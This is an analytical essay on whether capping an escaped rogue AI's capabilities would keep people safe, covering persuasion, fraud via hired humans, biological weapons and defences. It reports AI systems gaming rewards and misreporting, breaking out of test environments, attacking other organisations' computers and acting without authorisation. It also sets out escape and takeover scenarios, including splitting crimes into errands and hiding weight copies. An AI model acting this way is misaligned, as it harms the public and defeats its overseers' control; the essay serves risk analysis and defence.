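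AI can persuade people to act as well as to change their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the contest with professional canvassers, AI also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as the canvassers did, though participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus.

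Signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so the result doesn't show that AI could talk nearly a fifth of people into a bombing. The AI also increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. AI seems good at prompting sympathetic people to do something easy. A rogue planning a serious crime would have to find the rare person who already wanted to commit it. Being able to talk to many people with little effort would help it search, but anyone it approached could report it, and some of those who seemed willing might be police.

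A capped rogue may find it easier to hire people who don't know what they are helping with. AI agents can advertise jobs for people on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes how an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 jobs on RentAHuman, which had drawn 50,953 applications. A third of the jobs were posted through software connections instead of the ordinary web page, though a person could have been behind any of them. Some jobs involved creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating someone or gathering information about a place. The median pay across all the jobs was $25.

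A rogue could split a crime into small errands, such as collecting a parcel or opening an account, so that no worker saw the whole plan. This works less well when a task needs rare skills, because someone with those skills is more likely to recognise what the work is for. This limit matters most for biological weapons, where a rogue would need people to do laboratory work.

### What can defenders do about it?

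Correcting false beliefs works well when people are paying attention. After GPT-4o with its safeguards removed had persuaded participants to believe a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them that the AI had misled them and had another copy rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The defence used the same kind of model as the attack, so defenders didn't need a capability lead. But they had the participant's full attention straight after the deception and an exact record of what the first AI had said, and defenders outside an experiment would usually have neither.

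False beliefs may also spread less easily than true ones. The share of people willing to post in support of a conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against the theory. When an AI argued for it, the share rose by at most 9 points, which could have been chance.

Checking facts is only a partial defence. More persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When told to use plenty of information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, down from 78%. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, and GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when instructed to say only true things. A rogue could mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, and fact-checkers would find nothing false.

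Software that looks for manipulation has a similar problem. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them because each message looked friendly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded. A filter that counted those tactics could therefore miss the most effective conversations.

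Warning people that they are talking to an AI may not help much in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A warning should do more against fraud, since a romance scam depends on the victim believing in a person who doesn't exist. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the FBI as saying that AI-generated content is becoming harder to detect.

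Defenders could instead verify who is human. This would make deception more expensive but wouldn't stop it, because a rogue can pay real people to pass the checks. Scam insiders told Gressel's team that profiles set up with someone's ID cost $70 to $100, and people on RentAHuman were being offered about $60 an hour to stand in for someone else.

Simple screening of job adverts looks more promising. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with only one false alarm. They tested the rules on the same adverts they had studied, so a rogue that reworded its adverts would probably evade them more often. Still, the site had no such screening, and adding it wouldn't require a frontier model. Banks could also delay large payments to new recipients, which might protect people who still believe the scammer.

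### Where does this leave the cap?

Mass persuasion alone is unlikely to let a capped rogue take over. Its effects fade, it has to compete for attention, and the rogue's opponents can use AI that argues at least as well. Private influence over a few powerful people is a more plausible route, but the experiments provide almost no evidence about it. They also don't settle whether a rogue could find someone willing to help it kill large numbers of people. A cap reduces that danger only to the extent that a successor would be better at finding and directing such a person.

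Fraud by a capped rogue could continue at a similar level for years, even if defenders screen adverts and block payments. New people keep becoming old, lonely or rich enough to be worth deceiving, and a trick that worked on one person will work on others who haven't heard of it.

Removal becomes even harder if the rogue wins real supporters. The 10-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit on one large hard drive. A person who believed deleting the rogue was wrong could keep a copy in a drawer, where no search of the internet would find it.

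## What could a capped rogue still do through biological weapons?

Biological weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a cap is a win. A company can replace stolen passwords after a hack, but once a disease spreads from person to person, it no longer depends on whoever released it, so deleting every copy of the rogue the next day would not stop it. The rogue needs to succeed only once, and it may already have been capable of that when it escaped. The defenders' growing lead may not help in time, because protection against disease depends largely on vaccines, masks, ventilation and other physical things that people have to make, test and deliver.

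The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a rogue AI at today's level is capable enough. The claim that protection is slow is stronger.

### Who would do the laboratory work?

A rogue AI might get laboratory work done by helping someone who already wants to kill large numbers of people, making plans and correcting mistakes. Or it might start the project itself and direct helpers who don't know what they are working on, or who are paid and don't ask.

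Few people want to make biological weapons, and some who tried have failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, spent years in the 1990s trying to make them but killed nobody with them. Much of what a laboratory worker needs is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready for the next step. A rogue could explain such skills but couldn't practise them for someone. However, Aum lacked a patient expert adviser, and a rogue in that role might have caught errors that the cult's own scientists missed.

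Unwitting helpers would be of limited use to a rogue, since skilled ones may realise what they are making and unskilled ones are likely to fail. The rogue would also know only what its helpers told or showed it, so it might not find out that a step had gone wrong. Automated laboratories that take instructions over the internet could weaken these limits if they don't check their customers.

### Does AI help in the laboratory as much as on paper?

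AI clearly helps people plan. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that biodefence experts scored the Claude users' plans much higher and found far fewer critical failures in them. With Opus 4, the average score was about two and a half times that of the internet-only group. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic science education, so it added stronger safeguards. A similar experiment in 2023, with weaker models, had found no significant difference.

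Later written tests point the same way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners with and without AI on sets of difficult biology questions, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial with PhD-level biologists. The laboratory trials look quite different:

| Who took part | What they did | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
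| Beginners | Answered written questions and coding problems | over 17% correct | about 5% correct |
| PhD-level biologists | Wrote a detailed plan | scored 0.64 out of 1 | scored 0.37 out of 1 |
| 153 beginners | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the largest public trial of its kind. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Participants with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial doesn't cause disease. They had safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The researchers randomly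 assigned 77 of the 153 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI did help people get further. More of its users reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they learned to keep cells alive and growing about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success across all the tasks 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner but were right no more often, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than anything else.

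This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But only nine people finished, so the trial could have missed a doubling in the success rate. It also showed that about one beginner in fifteen could complete the core tasks in eight weeks without AI. Their job was much easier than an attacker's, because they had a well-stocked laboratory and nothing to hide, but their success suggests that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than some people hope. Anthropic was similarly surprised by a 2024 pilot with eight people and simpler tasks, in which everyone did better than expected and AI made no visible difference.

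A rogue might also be a better helper than a chatbot. Participants in the Active Site trial had to know what to ask, and many didn't. A rogue with a goal of its own would ask the questions itself, demand photographs and insist that people repeat any step that looked wrong. No published trial seems to have measured how much difference this makes.

The models have also improved since 2025, though experts who tested them late in 2026 still found serious weaknesses. In September, biologists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert who has tested Anthropic's models has yet given one a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. According to Anthropic's system card, some of the model's figures were guesses, some were wrong by a factor of ten, and it understated practical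 obstacles until challenged. Expert users tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward.

The people a rogue could help most are probably those who already have some training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes a similar point, that models can write protocols and solve specific problems for people who know what to ask for. There are far fewer of these people than beginners, but they need much less help. We also know the least about them, since there seem to be no published laboratory trials of AI with experienced biologists.

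The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the same gap between designing a plan and being able to carry it out. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of a 16-hour exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, while their estimate for work done with the weaker Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

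### What would a cap prevent, and what would a rogue copy lack?

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, reviewed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety, it saw a "very low but not negligible" risk that the model would substantially enable a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, it judged the risk low, but with substantial uncertainty.

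Anthropic also distinguishes known weapons from new ones. As a precaution, it assumes that its strongest models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, but it has concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. This is partly because the model seldom has original ideas and judges its own plans poorly. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI similarly rates GPT-6 Astra's biological and chemical risk as High, the level below that of a model able to create a novel threat on its own.

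If these judgements are right, a rogue capped at the level of late 2026 would remain unable to help design anything worse than what already exists, while a successor might be able to. This is a substantial benefit, and people who dismiss capping because today's models are already dangerous tend to overlook it. But the benefit depends on when the rogue escapes, and assessments can change quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a December 2024 review by researchers from several universities and companies found no immediate risk from existing models. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its own models were approaching "high risk".

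SecureBio's ratings also describe a model running under Anthropic's control, where much of the protection lies outside the weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers watch for dangerous biology requests to Claude Fable 5 and redirect them to a less capable model. Anthropic's assessments had shown that without this protection, Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities they could not find anywhere else. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks. The classifiers are separate programs, so an escaped copy of the weights would not include them.

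A rogue AI would also operate without the company staff who look for suspicious customers. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed Anthropic's misuse report and called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models. Nobody would block such people from working with a rogue. Company safeguards have gaps, though. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

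How much a rogue would add to the threat depends on what else a malicious person could use. Anyone can already download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. A rogue that had escaped from a leading company would at first be a better adviser than these models, but as they caught up, it would offer less and less that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. By then, defenders would need protection against people using AI whether or not a rogue existed. The rogue would still have aims of its own, however, and could seek out accomplices, which an open-weight model on someone's computer doesn't do.

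### How far along are the defences?

In 2026, the research organisation RAND published nine strategies for reducing the danger. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises RAND's view of the risk as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable", if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop the right safeguards. The main defences are at very different stages, and AI would speed up some much more than others.

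Screening DNA orders is the earliest chance to stop an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily and say they account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The remaining 20% matters more than its size suggests, because an attacker can choose its supplier. Better AI could help recognise dangerous sequences, and a supplier could install improved software in a day, but it takes a law to make an unwilling supplier use it. The US tied screening to federal research funding in 2024, then ordered a rewrite of the rules in 2025 before they had fully taken effect.

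Early detection of an attack gives everyone more time to respond. Hospitals may notice unusual illnesses, and sewage can contain traces of a disease before many people see a doctor. The US sewage monitoring programme now has more than a thousand sites covering over a third of the population, but it tests mainly for known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new one, though few sites do this. AI can interpret the sequences faster than people can, but people still have to collect the samples, pay for the sequencing and act on a warning that might be false.

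Protective equipment can work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet, since a good mask filters out particles whatever they contain. At the start of 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million close-fitting N95 masks and 30 million surgical masks. Officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion masks in a year of severe pandemic, so the stockpile held little more than 1% of that. Existing reusable respirators would last much longer than disposable masks. A more capable AI would add little to this defense, which mostly lacks money, storage space and factories.

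Clean indoor air has the same advantage and needs no effort from the people breathing it. Building owners can bring in more outdoor air, filter it, or install ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published its first standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but owners must follow it only where a law or building code requires it. Most buildings were designed for comfort rather than infection control, and refitting a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take years. AI might find cheaper designs or identify the buildings that need work most urgently, but electricians and ventilation engineers would still have to visit each building.

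Drugs and vaccines usually come last, because scientists have to identify the pathogen and then test the drug or vaccine on people. Pfizer first made the active ingredient of its Covid pill in July 2020, and the US authorised the pill 17 months later, even though the company had a head start from research on an earlier coronavirus. AI could greatly shorten the search for a promising compound, but it would probably save much less of the time needed to test whether the compound is safe and works.

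### Why would a vaccine designed in a day take months to arrive?

An AI that instantly designed Moderna's Covid vaccine would have saved three days. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the vaccine's design by 13 January. The US authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later.

The wait also continued after authorisation. A year after the first vaccinations, more than half of the world's population had received at least one dose of a Covid vaccine, but in the poorest countries fewer than one person in ten had.

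To see how much a capability lead might change this, suppose that an attack infects 100 people and that the total number infected doubles every 14 days. Doctors notice the outbreak after 30 days. Defenders with excellent AI design a vaccine in one day, spend 100 days testing and approving it, and take another 120 days to make enough and vaccinate half the population. (The 100 days are optimistic. An international campaign has adopted roughly that figure as a goal for future pandemics.) After *t* days, the number of people infected is

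100 × 2^(*t*/14).

The people waiting for the vaccine get it on day 251, by which time about 25 million have caught the disease. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| What changes | Day when half the population has the vaccine | Infected by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (design takes one day) | 251 | 25 million |
| Design takes ten days | 260 | 39 million |
| Design takes one hour | 250 | 24 million |
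| Doctors notice two weeks earlier | 237 | 12 million |
| Masks and clean air slow the doubling to 21 days | 251 | 0.4 million |

Cutting vaccine design time from ten days to one prevents 14 million infections, but vaccine makers were already close to that speed in 2020. Going from a day to an hour, which might require a far more capable AI, reduces infections by only about 5%. Slowing the spread reduces them by 98%, using equipment that people could install before the attack, and requires no improvement in AI. These figures are illustrative, since real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, and a vaccine starts to help before half the population has it.

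A lead would help much more if it shortened the 220 days after the design is ready. Cutting them by a fifth would save 44 days and prevent nearly nine in ten of the infections. AI might well help by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, planning trials or finding bottlenecks in factories. But its help would be limited, because the body takes weeks to build up immunity after a dose and some side effects take time to appear. Regulators would also have to accept less evidence from human trials, and any new factory would have to be built before it could make vaccines.

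Anthropic's tests include an example of defenders using AI to plan a response quickly. Five biologists, working with specialists in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought they couldn't have done it without Mythos 5.1, and the graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from those of the other biologists. But these were research plans, which would still have to be carried out before they could protect any crops. The Center for AI Safety similarly concludes that advanced AI could support the development of vaccines against a deadly human disease, but that the response would still take a long time and many people would die in the meantime.

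### What could a few years' delay be worth?

These defences take a long time to build, which is another argument for capping. If schools and hospitals need several years to install air-cleaning equipment, a cap that holds that long might give them enough time. Without a cap, a successor able to help design new weapons might appear before they finish.

Most of these defences would also protect people from terrorists, hostile governments, laboratory accidents and natural epidemics, which makes them easier to justify paying for. They would even make ordinary winter illnesses less common. Defenders could build them up without keeping a capability lead over the rogue, because an air filter can catch germs even if the AI that helped to make them is more capable than the defenders' own.

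Preparation can also shorten the months between designing a vaccine and delivering it. Scientists can develop and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, leaving less to test when a related virus appears. Governments can keep factories ready, and regulators can agree in advance how an emergency trial should work. A rogue that stays at the same level would then face a society that is harder to hurt each year, much as supporters of capping expect.

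Governments may not use the time a cap would give them. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million in total, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna had designed in three days. Stockpiles of masks and drugs also shrink unless someone replaces the items that expire.

A cap therefore helps most in a country that already knows which defenses it wants to build. Even there, the first years are the most dangerous, because the rogue has all its abilities from the day it escapes, while work on ventilation has barely started. A rogue at the level of late 2026 would probably not help anyone cause mass casualties in that time, because the laboratory work is hard and its advice is unreliable. But if it did, the defenders would have failed by the standard of no mass casualties, even if protection later improved.

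## Will the defenders' AI keep improving, and can it be used?

A cap is supposed to work because the defenders' AI keeps improving while the rogue's doesn't. But an escape would be strong evidence that the developer didn't know how to make its model act as intended. The sensible response might be to stop building more capable models until someone found out what had gone wrong, and then the defenders' AI would stop improving too. Even if development continued, the defenders might not trust their best models enough to use them.

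### Did the companies stop in 2026?

Two leading AI companies slowed model development in 2026, although neither had lost control of a model's weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its reasons included its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have hacking skills at the level OpenAI calls critical.

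Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had restarted most of this training by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November, it delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment before it went ahead.

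A six-week delay in pretraining delays progress by less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. But if METR's whole time-horizon trend slipped by three days, the longest tasks the best models could do would be less than 2% shorter, so a delay of that size makes almost no difference to the defenders' lead.

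Even the six weeks are hard to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing on 26 October, that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

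Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. He suggested 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model as Lifland to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

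| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These figures come from one forecasting model and are very uncertain. They assume that companies follow the rule throughout a period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

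So far, safety concerns have not stopped the leading companies from improving their AI. This supports the case for capping, but it may not be a good guide to what would happen after a real escape. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but also reports his promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. If a model escaped and killed people, the company would find that evidence hard to ignore.

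The pause might then last much longer than six weeks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If METR's trend would otherwise have continued, the defenders would forgo a hundredfold increase in their AI's time horizon during a two-year pause.

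### Which lead would a pause give up?

Pausing AI development doesn't reduce the defenders' lead over a rogue that is truly capped. If their best model can do tasks ten times as long as the rogue can, that will still be true after a two-year pause. The lead stops growing, but defenders can keep patching software and installing air filters, so harm from the rogue can still fall.

Companies and governments fear losing their lead over their human rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A company acting alone has even less room to pause, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei.

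Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, uses "burning a lead" to describe a developer using its advantage to do safety work. This gives the developer only as much time as it is ahead. But Carlsmith argues that rivals may have less reason to race than they think. In his hypothetical example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival is going to rush, getting there first reduces the risk from 60% to 50%. But if your rival is going to wait, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so it can make sense for you to wait too.

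Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does. A known rogue AI might help both governments reach the safer outcome by convincing them that the danger is real. But Carlsmith warns that the example fails if one side doesn't believe in the risk, because that side may rush anyway.

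If the rogue can switch to newer models, the defenders' lead over it depends on the leading developers' lead over open-weight developers. Suppose the leading developers stopped while open-weight developers seven months behind them kept going. After about seven months, the rogue could download a model as good as the defenders' best. Defenders could download the same models, so the rogue wouldn't pull ahead, but the defenders would have lost the lead that was meant to protect them.

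Catching up would probably take longer if the followers depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, because they learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and avoid expensive mistakes. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If losing a leader halved their speed, they would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap. The article concludes that the US could slow down and stay ahead, but this may not apply to a long pause, because it considers limits on research and delays in releasing models, which are milder than a complete stop.

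### Would a rogue make it harder to pause?

Participants in the 2024 forum exchange about self-copying AI disagreed about this. Ryan Greenblatt feared that rogue AIs would overtake companies that slowed down. He guessed that having quite powerful AIs on the loose might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. If he meant a relative reduction, a 50% chance of success would fall to 40%.

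He expected human AI projects to be hard to slow down even after clear signs of danger, but thought rogues could be even harder to stop. Human projects need employees, which could make them easier to track and shut down. A rogue needs few or none, and its own copies would give it a vast supply of skilled labour.

Richard Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle rogue AIs. He argued that a rogue AI would be easier to detect if it ran more copies of itself, and that stopping it from stealing money might be hard but stopping it from spending the money on compute should be easier. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the risk but thought some would remain, because he doubted anyone could easily stop people from buying or renting single eight-GPU servers.

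Both may be right, but about different tasks. To enforce a pause, governments would have to know who owns large clusters of chips and what those clusters are doing, and they would need the same information to stop a rogue from training a successor. Greenblatt's eight-GPU servers matter mostly for running a model, which a cap would still allow. A pause and a cap on training could therefore share the same inspectors, records and laws. Research that needs little compute would still be a problem. If a rogue's many copies found a way to train with much less compute, the rogue might make progress even during a pause, using machines too small for anyone to inspect.

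A comment in a related discussion describes what could happen without a cap. A model escapes, and nobody understands why it was misaligned. The developer has been relying on that model for most of its own work and has no clear way to avoid the same problem in the next one. The escaped model looks likely to build something much more powerful within a year, so the defenders feel forced to race ahead, using large amounts of labour from AI that they know is probably misaligned.

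A reliable cap removes the defenders' reason to race the rogue AI. If the rogue can't train a successor, the defenders have time to investigate. This may be a better argument for capping than the usual one, because it doesn't depend on defenders continuing to scale up AI that they don't know how to align.

### Could the defenders' AI share the rogue's faults?

If the defenders' models went through the same training as the rogue, whatever made the rogue dangerous may have affected them too. This would resemble what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several safety devices at once. A power station with three backup pumps, for example, can lose all of them to one flood if they stand in the same basement.

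Suppose one in ten training processes has a serious hidden flaw. A flawed process produces a model that goes rogue 20% of the time, while a sound one does so only 1% of the time. Once a model has gone rogue, the probability that its training process was flawed is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 69%.

Before the escape, there was a 10% chance that the developer's process was flawed. The escape raises that to 69%, which is also the chance that any other model from the same process was produced by a flawed one. Having several of these models check one another would help less than it seems to, because they might all miss the same problem.

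There is good evidence that flawed training can cause this sort of behaviour. Anthropic found that its worst problems came disproportionately from training tasks that a model could cheat on, or couldn't complete without cheating. To test the effect, it trained a large Claude model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' computers, interfered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

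Anthropic had not kept all such tasks out of its real training. When it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, it found problems with more than 10% of the tasks. Human reviewers had also dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms.

A model from a different company may be safer for defenders to use than one from the rogue's own developer, but it might not avoid a common cause, because companies that use similar methods can make similar mistakes. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar explanations for their models' behaviour, both partly blaming their reinforcement learning tasks.

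The kind of fault the models share also matters. According to Nolan, Redwood Research described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as score-seeking, with no sign of a longer-term scheme. A defender with this fault would have no particular reason to help a rogue, but it might cheat at its own job, for example by reporting that a network was clean because that was the quickest way to finish the task. This would be dangerous, but people could catch it by planting test intrusions and checking whether the AI found them. A model that had a hidden goal of helping the rogue would be much harder to catch, because it could pass the tests and then deliberately miss the rogue's real intrusions. The 2026 incidents are evidence of score-seeking, but they provide little evidence about whether models would secretly help a rogue.

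Models in public use mostly behave well in ordinary work, but developers can't yet reliably predict when they won't. Anthropic assessed the overall risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos 5 as low. The model later took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, though it was running without its usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on his blog that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

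Defenders can examine their own models and change them. They also still have the original copy of the rogue's weights, so they can run that model in isolation, test it in different situations and examine its internals for the cause of the rogue's behaviour. Anthropic is doing this kind of work on the models involved in its incidents by replaying their decisions with small changes to the situation. It has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

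Developers can sometimes undo bad training too. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. The company threw away three days of training, changed the tasks and started again from an earlier version. This worked because someone noticed the problem early, but training can also teach a model to hide a fault. Anthropic therefore tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its private reasoning, though it found that some of its training runs had done so by accident.

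If defenders can't remove a fault, they can restrict the model that has it. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and sends anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If the system raises its most serious alarm and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The system uses about 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitors. Defenders who started with a large advantage in compute could spare that much, though the rogue's own copies would run without such checks.

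Restrictions work best where people can check the result without trusting the AI. Engineers can confirm a software flaw that a model finds, and they can read and test a patch that it writes. Advice on which foreign server to disable in the next ten minutes is much harder to check.

### Would people let the defenders' AI act?

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that good AI would often fail to stop bad AI even if the two were equally powerful. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least the full range of human abilities.) Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them do what is needed, and responsible owners would be reluctant to use their AI aggressively.

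For example, suppose a defensive AI discovers copies of the rogue on 50,000 home routers in 40 countries and proposes to break into the routers and delete the copies. Doing so without the owners' permission would be illegal in many of those countries. The company's engineers can't read all of the AI's code in time, so they don't know whether it would leave something else on the routers. Some of the routers may connect medical equipment, and nobody wants to be responsible for disconnecting it. By the time lawyers, engineers and managers have agreed on a smaller operation, the rogue, which needed nobody's approval to break into the routers, has moved.

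Barten and Martin argue that the law limits defensive AI because the AI is aligned. It does what its owners want, and they can be sued or prosecuted. If it broke the law anyway, a public backlash could follow, and would be greater the more powerful the AI was. In an extreme case, the AI might have to take over the world to keep operating even slightly outside the law.

Byrnes thought that ordinary cybersecurity, international cooperation and a more resilient society were unlikely to be enough, which in his view left only extreme measures: forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI, letting friendly AGIs act without human correction, or building an enormous defensive system after a catastrophe. He considered none of these likely to happen. Letting friendly AGIs act without correction would also mean that the defenders gave up control of their own AI, which would then be a rogue by the definition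 used here, even if its aims were kind.

These arguments apply with less force to a capped rogue. Byrnes had in mind AGIs that could cause a catastrophe unless someone stopped them quickly, and causing one would be difficult for a model at the level of late 2026. Ignoring the rules also puts the rogue at a disadvantage. In an older forum discussion of out-of-control AGIs, Max Ra expected people to be very hostile to any AI that lied, cheated or stole, or that nobody had verified to be safe. A known rogue would have to pretend to be someone else to sign a contract or ask the police for help.

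Much useful defence also needs no special permission, since an organisation can search its own computers for intruders without a new law. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team and AI agents stopped them on the company's own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged.

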